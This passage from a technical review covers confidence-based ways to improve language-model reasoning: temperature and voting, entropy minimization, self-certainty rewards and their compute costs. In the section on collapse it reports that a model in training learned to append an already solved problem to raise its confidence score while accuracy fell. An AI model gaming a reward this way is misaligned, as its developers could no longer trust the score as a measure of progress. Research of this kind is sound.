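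These recommendations only partly agree with the peak near 1 in the other study, and newer evidence is mixed. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested voting with a model that refines text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 improved the GSM8K score by 1.2 points but lowered MATH by 0.7 and TruthfulQA by 0.4. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* samples at several temperatures instead of choosing one, takes a vote at each, and then votes again among the winners.

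### Sampling before filtering

No published study seems to have tested how temperature affects confidence-filtered voting. Fu and colleagues didn't vary the temperature in their main comparison of rules. The studies of plain voting suggest setting a moderate temperature, sampling the whole pool, and then filtering and counting. If strong sharpening stops the model from sampling a minority answer, filtering can't recover it. Sampling the whole pool before filtering also lets a user compare the filtered and plain votes on the same traces without generating more.

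The temperature should probably be chosen for the number of traces that vote, not the number sampled. For example, keeping 10% of 128 traces leaves about 13 votes. Du and colleagues found that the best temperature range changed slowly beyond 32 traces, so a vote among 13 may need a lower temperature. But a filter could also make a higher temperature safer by removing the incoherent traces that high temperatures produce. Liu and colleagues found that, with 128 traces, DeepConf's scores barely changed the majority answer except when a 10% filter greatly reduced the number of votes.

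A strict filter is itself a form of sharpening, so sampling first doesn't remove the conflict. If the confidence score ranks traces by probability, keeping the top 10% on the second problem in the example would leave only votes for the wrong answer. Even keeping 90% would make the wrong answer win. Of every 1,000 traces, the filter would keep all 400 with the leading wrong answer and, on average, 375 of the 450 correct ones.

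## What does training on the same confidence signals achieve?

Selection and sharpening leave the model unchanged, so they have to be repeated for every question. Training on a confidence score changes the weights, so the effect carries over to new prompts, and later answers take no more compute than ordinary sampling. But the score comes from the model's own probabilities, so it shifts as the weights change, and training can raise it without improving the answers.

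### Four methods and their main results

Agarwal and colleagues tested two training methods alongside EM-INF. EM-FT samples one response to each unlabelled prompt and uses gradient descent on the weights to lower the entropy of the next-token distributions along that response. EM-RL samples four responses per prompt and uses reinforcement learning to make the more confident ones more probable. The sequence version of EM-RL rewards a response with its total log-probability, and the token version with the negative sum of its token entropies. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 24.9% on the five sets of mathematics problems used to test EM-INF. Training on unlabelled prompts raised this to 40.2% with EM-FT, 41.6% with the sequence version of EM-RL and 42.9% with the token version. Reinforcement learning with checked answers reached 43.9% using RLOO and 42.1% using GRPO.

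*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Intuitor, which is GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. After training on 7,500 MATH problems without their answers, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, while GRPO with the answers reached 63.6%. These scores use greedy decoding, so sharpening each token's distribution can't explain the gain. Intuitor also raised the model's score on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO scored 8.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO scored slightly higher than Intuitor on LiveCodeBench, 20.0% to 19.0%.

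RENT, from Prabhudesai and colleagues, rewards a trace with the negative of its mean token entropy. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on five benchmarks from 50.2% to 57.7%. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer raised the average to 55.9%, and Intuitor raised it to 55.5%. RENT's lead over both comes largely from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On every benchmark except GSM8K, RENT trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers. On GSM8K, five of the six models gained only 0.2 to 1.1 points, and Mistral-7B gained 11.1. Intuitor is therefore better evidence that the effect carries over to new questions.

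In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) lower token entropy directly, as EM-FT does, but train on a single prompt for ten steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six tests of mathematics, logic and programming rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. A single word problem can't teach a model competition mathematics, so the gain must come from changing how the model uses abilities it already has. Gao and colleagues likewise call entropy minimization a tool for shaping a distribution, not a way of learning.

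### Two ways to lower entropy

The entropy of the distribution over traces equals the sum of the token entropies, averaged over the traces that the model writes. Training can lower it by narrowing the distribution at each step, or by steering the model towards traces whose steps are already narrow. Both appear in the gradient:

∇H = E[Σₜ ∇Hₜ] + E[(Σₜ Hₜ) ∇log π(y)]

Here π is the model in training, y is a sampled trace, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights. EM-FT uses only the left term, which narrows the distribution at each step, and the token version of EM-RL uses only the right term, which favours some paths over others. The sequence version of EM-RL follows the whole gradient on average.

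The two terms can change a token's probability in opposite directions. In the two-token example used to explain power sampling, EM-FT raises the probability of b, because b is already the more likely first token. The token version of EM-RL raises the probability of a, because the step after a has no entropy, and the whole gradient also raises it. EM-FT is thus the trained counterpart of sampling at a low temperature, while EM-RL is closer to sharpening the distribution over whole traces.

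Letting the score move with the model also changes where training is heading. If the reward were the frozen original model's log-probability, log p(y), the optimum would be the power distribution, in which many traces can keep some probability. The sequence version of EM-RL rewards log π(y) instead and subtracts a penalty for departing from p, with weight β. The quantity to maximise is

(1 − β) E[log π(y)] + β E[log p(y)]

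The left-hand term is largest when all the probability is on one trace, whichever trace that is. Only the right-hand term rewards traces to which the original model gave high probability. Agarwal and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.001, so almost nothing in the objective stops the model from becoming completely confident in a bad trace.

The results therefore depend heavily on when training stops. Agarwal and colleagues stopped EM-FT after 40 steps and EM-RL after 100, based on accuracy on a validation set. This required some labels, even though the training prompts had none.

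### Imitating best-of-N

Training can also teach a model to reproduce the results of selection. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) analysed a procedure that samples N responses to each of n prompts, keeps the one with the highest total log-probability for each prompt, and fine-tunes the model on the kept responses. The aim is for the model to produce in one attempt what best-of-N needs N attempts to find.

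Their target is the original model's most probable response, y*. They call a model sharpened if it gives y* a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Any δ below one half is enough in practice, because greedy decoding is then certain to find y*.

The difficulty depends on how often the original model produces y* to begin with. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

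C = E[1 / p(y* | x)]

where the average is over prompts x. They prove that the procedure works with N proportional to (C/ε) log(1/δ) and n proportional to log|Π| / (δε), where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. The total number of samples is then proportional to C log|Π| log(1/δ) / (δε²). They also prove that any method limited to sampling responses and evaluating their probabilities needs about C log|Π| / ε² samples in the worst case, so for a fixed δ the procedure is close to the best possible.

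If y* has a probability of 0.01, it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. C averages the reciprocal of y*'s probability across prompts, so a few prompts where y* is very unlikely can dominate it. For example, if y* has a probability of 0.5 on 99 prompts and one in a million on another, C is about 10,000.

The guarantee is very weak for long reasoning. A 600-token solution with a log-probability of −60 turns up about once in 10²⁶ attempts. Huang and colleagues suggest that C may be small in practice, citing work in which a modest number of samples usually includes a good response. But the model can word a correct answer in countless ways, so a correct answer is far more common than any one wording. Huang and colleagues do give a version of the theory that accepts nearly optimal responses and needs much less coverage. The theory also doesn't address whether y* is correct, which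 has to be tested by experiment.

Reinforcement learning with log p(y) as the reward can sometimes avoid the dependence on C if the algorithm explores responses that the model seldom samples. Huang and colleagues show that, for one simple class of models, exploration reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in the number of parameters. Unlike imitation, this method requires y* to be clearly more probable than the next most probable response.

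Huang and colleagues tested both selection and training on the same models. Without training, choosing the most probable of 50 responses beat sampling at a temperature of 1 for every combination of model and task. It also beat greedy decoding on at least one task for each model, though not on all tasks. They then fine-tuned on the chosen responses in four of the combinations where selection had looked most promising. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, accuracy rose by 19.2% for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, 12.5% on the logic problems in ProntoQA and 1.8% on GSM8K, and by 8.9% for Mistral-7B on MATH, with an uncertainty of 5.6. These are relative gains, not percentage points, and they come from the best checkpoint of each run. They show that fine-tuning can give a model some of the benefit of best-of-N selection, at least where that selection works.

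### One model, both routes

Agarwal and colleagues tested all the methods only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that model provides the closest comparison of training and inference. The table gives the average score across the five sets of mathematics problems and the approximate number of problems solved out of 1,619, calculated from the percentages.

| Method | Average (%) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
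| Unmodified | 19.6 | 386 |
| EM-RL, token version | 19.9 | 382 |
| EM-FT | 20.5 | 394 |
| EM-RL, sequence version | 20.5 | 392 |
| EM-INF | 21.7 | 410 |
| Adaptive temperature | 23.1 | 422 |
| RLOO, checked answers | 25.6 | 496 |

Entropy training hardly changed the number of problems solved. The average score of the sequence version of EM-RL rose by almost a point because it solved about six more of the 90 AIME problems, but it solved about 11 fewer of the 272 Minerva problems. Both inference-time methods did better than all three entropy-trained models, and RLOO did much better than everything else.

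The inference-time runs used one trace at a temperature of 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues don't give the temperature for the trained models, but the unmodified model has the same scores in both sets of results, apart from rounding, which suggests that the settings matched. They attribute the poor results of training to Llama's weaker mathematical ability, but that can't fully explain them, since EM-INF and adaptive temperature rely on the same confidence.

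RENT gives a more favourable picture of training. Prabhudesai and colleagues used three of the instruction-tuned models on which Agarwal and colleagues tested EM-INF. The next table gives the change in percentage points from each paper's own unmodified model, and includes the format-only control from the RENT paper:

| Model and test | Format control | RENT | Adaptive temperature | EM-INF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
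| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | +3.7 | +5.2 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC | +4.4 | +11.8 | +7.2 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | +1.2 | +6.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | +3.5 | +9.5 | +9.6 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | +3.9 | +4.8 | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | +6.5 | +9.6 | +7.2 | +6.0 |

RENT gained more than adaptive temperature in five of the six rows. The difference is clearest on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at about 28 problems. On AMC, which has 83 problems, the largest difference is about four. RENT had the advantage of training on the same questions it was tested on. Its unmodified models may also have sampled at a temperature above 0.1, which would have left more room for any kind of sharpening to improve the results.

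Entropy training helped Llama in one paper but not in the other, and it is hard to tell why. RENT averages entropy over the trace, whereas EM-RL sums it and so penalises long answers. RENT also trained on the test questions. Either difference could matter. When Talwar and colleagues compared power samplers with Power-RLOO, which worked better also depended on the model.

### How much of the gain is format?

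The token version of EM-RL added 18 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only 0.3 with Llama, probably in part because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the grader scores only what is inside the last "boxed" marker. A model that solves a problem but doesn't box the answer, or keeps writing and boxes something else, gets no credit. Training that fixes only this will look like a large gain in reasoning.

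In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% on the competition problems in MATH500 but only 48.0% on GSM8K, which is grade-school arithmetic. Training with Intuitor added 4.0 points on MATH500 and 38.4 on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.2% on GSM8K because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and it reached 71.1% after training. The model can't have learned arithmetic from its own confidence, so it must already have had most of that ability.

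The format control in RENT gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain in instruction-tuned models comes from learning format. Averaged over six models and five benchmarks, accuracy was 39.9% before training, 42.7% with the format reward alone and 45.6% with RENT. The format reward therefore achieved about half of RENT's gain overall, and between a third and two-thirds of it for each model. This share could well be larger for base models, which have more to learn about format.

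Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random rewards, and it scored within 0.4 points of the format control on all five benchmarks. Either the model also learns the format from random rewards, or something else about the set-up raises both scores. In either case, RENT beats these controls by about five points for this model, which is a better estimate of what confidence contributes than the full 7.5-point gain.

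No such control exists for EM-RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but scores from other papers suggest how much the starting point matters. The unmodified model scored 43.8% on MATH500 in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, 49.6% in Karan and Du's and 53.0% in Gao and colleagues'. Karan and Du then reached 69.0% without training by lowering the temperature, while the token version of EM-RL reached 70.8%. The prompts and graders differ, so the comparison is loose, but much of EM-RL's gain on this benchmark may have been possible without training.

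Programming gives a cleaner test, because Agarwal and colleagues started from a model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The token version of EM-RL raised its average on two benchmarks from 22.3% to 27.0%, while RLOO reached 27.5%. This is a real gain if it holds up, though only about a quarter as large as the one in mathematics. EM-FT added only half a point.

### Falling accuracy and collapse

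Training on confidence often improves a model at first and then makes it worse. In one-shot entropy minimization, accuracy peaked at about step 10 and then fell, while the entropy loss kept going down. With identical settings, results varied by up to a factor of two between random seeds. Gao and colleagues report peak scores, and they chose a training temperature of 0.5 partly because the wider spread of results gave better peaks. They chose a prompt that the model answers correctly only some of the time, and identifying such a prompt requires a checked answer. Someone who ran the method once, with an arbitrary prompt and no labelled test, should expect less than 51.1%.

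The method also did little for models that had less to gain. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 32.0% to 33.1%, but its MATH500 score fell from 49.0% to 42.6%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 50.3% to 49.8%, and SimpleRL-Zoo, a model already trained on checked answers, fell from 49.3% to 44.5%.

When Zhao and colleagues used the frozen original model to score self-certainty, the model in training began after about 100 steps to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved, which raised its average score. Its responses suddenly grew longer and its accuracy collapsed. Using scores from the model in training prevented this. Zhao and colleagues also tried raising self-certainty by direct gradient descent instead of using it as a reward, but accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

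In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, other confidence scores worked less well as rewards than Intuitor's. When trained with negative entropy, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt, while Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak as with Intuitor, then declined steadily. Rewarding total log-probability made responses shorter and shorter, and dividing it by length made them too long. RENT succeeded with negative entropy, so this signal does not always fail. However, RENT used instruction-tuned models, and Zhao and colleagues attribute their worst collapse to repetition already present in a weak base model.

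Intuitor can fail too. Its original settings failed immediately on Qwen2.5-7B, which tended to answer the question and then start on another, and training made this worse. A simpler system prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per question fixed the problem. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) finds that Intuitor's reward can keep rising late in training as accuracy falls. Self-certainty also became more uneven within responses, so a response could have a high average despite stretches of low confidence. In one example, average self-certainty rose by about 8% between the best checkpoint and the last, but the model still gave a wrong answer after repeatedly checking its work.

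Training on confidence doesn't help with some tasks, such as predicting a particular person's beliefs, because what a model finds likely is a poor guide to what that person believes. Agarwal and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 52 statements reflecting one person's views, taken from the World Values Survey, and asked which of several further statements that person would choose. The model was right 65.9% of the time before training and 66.0% to 66.3% after it. The best result is about 22 more correct answers out of 5,400, which is within the range of chance.

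Confidence training seems most useful as preparation for training on checked answers. Qwen2.5-3B scored 67.2% on MATH500 after one pass of Intuitor followed by one of GRPO, compared with 64.4% after two passes of GRPO. Averaging the two training signals gave 63.2%. Gao and colleagues also found that training on checked answers after entropy minimization brought steady gains, while the reverse order brought a steady decline.

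### What a frozen model avoids

A model whose weights don't change starts every question from the same distribution. A confident mistake on one question doesn't affect the next, so the model can't drift into repetition or lose skills over time. The user doesn't have to choose when to stop training or worry about an unlucky training run, and can switch off a method that turns out to do harm.

Selection also limits how much a faulty score can distort the output. Best-of-N can raise the probability of any trace by at most a factor of N. If a model appends an already solved problem once in a million responses, best-of-64 will return such a response at most about once in 16,000 questions, however highly it scores. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update makes these responses more common in the next batch.

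If the model is most confident in a wrong answer, filtering and sharpening at inference time favour that answer just as training does. Both approaches also share the length bias. Training on total log-probability shortened responses in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and Huang and colleagues found that selecting by it could make best-of-N worse as N grew, because it picked short answers with too little reasoning. They saw a similar decline with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. I expect inference-time methods to fail on the individual-values task for the same reason, though Agarwal and colleagues didn't try EM-INF on it.

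### When does training pay for itself?

Training uses a lot of compute once, whereas methods that sample many traces use extra compute on every question. Agarwal and colleagues count 2 floating-point operations per parameter for each token that a model generates or reads, and 6 for each token it trains on. Generating one response and training on it therefore takes as much compute as generating four. EM-FT did this 512 times per step for 40 steps, which is equivalent to generating about 82,000 responses. EM-RL uses as much compute per prompt as generating 20 responses, because it samples four, runs the original model over them for the penalty, and trains on all four. With 512 prompts per step and 100 steps, that is equivalent to generating about 1,024,000 responses.

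The paper reports totals of 1.01 × 10¹⁷ operations for EM-FT and 1.3 × 10¹⁸ for EM-RL. With 7 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens per response, however, its formula gives 4.7 × 10¹⁸ and 5.9 × 10¹⁹, about 45 times as much. Shorter responses would explain the difference only if they averaged about 90 tokens, which is implausible for mathematics.

If an inference-time method uses as many tokens as k ordinary responses, training takes less total compute once the model has answered more than T/(k − 1) questions, where T is the training compute measured in responses. Response length cancels out if it is the same in training and in use. The table gives this threshold for votes of different sizes and for power sampling, which Karan and Du estimate uses 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The entry for Intuitor assumes one pass over 7,500 problems with seven responses each, and the entry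 for one-shot entropy minimization assumes 64 responses per step.

| Training method | Cost in responses | Vote of 4 | Power sampling | Vote of 16 | Vote of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 2,560 | 850 | 330 | 170 | 5 |
| EM-FT | 82,000 | 27,000 | 10,400 | 5,500 | 160 |
| Intuitor | 262,500 | 87,500 | 33,500 | 17,500 | 510 |
| EM-RL | 1,024,000 | 341,000 | 131,000 | 68,000 | 2,000 |

A busy service would pass most of these thresholds within days, while someone with a few hundred contest problems would pass hardly any. The figures exclude failed runs and validation. For instance, training with 16 seeds and keeping the best would raise the one-shot method's total from 2,560 responses to about 41,000. The figures also apply only if the two routes are equally accurate, which has to be checked for each model.

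Training always uses more computation in total than EM-INF or a lower temperature, because these methods generate only one trace and add almost no computation to it. Training is therefore worthwhile only if it gives higher accuracy. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only training on checked answers was more accurate than these methods.
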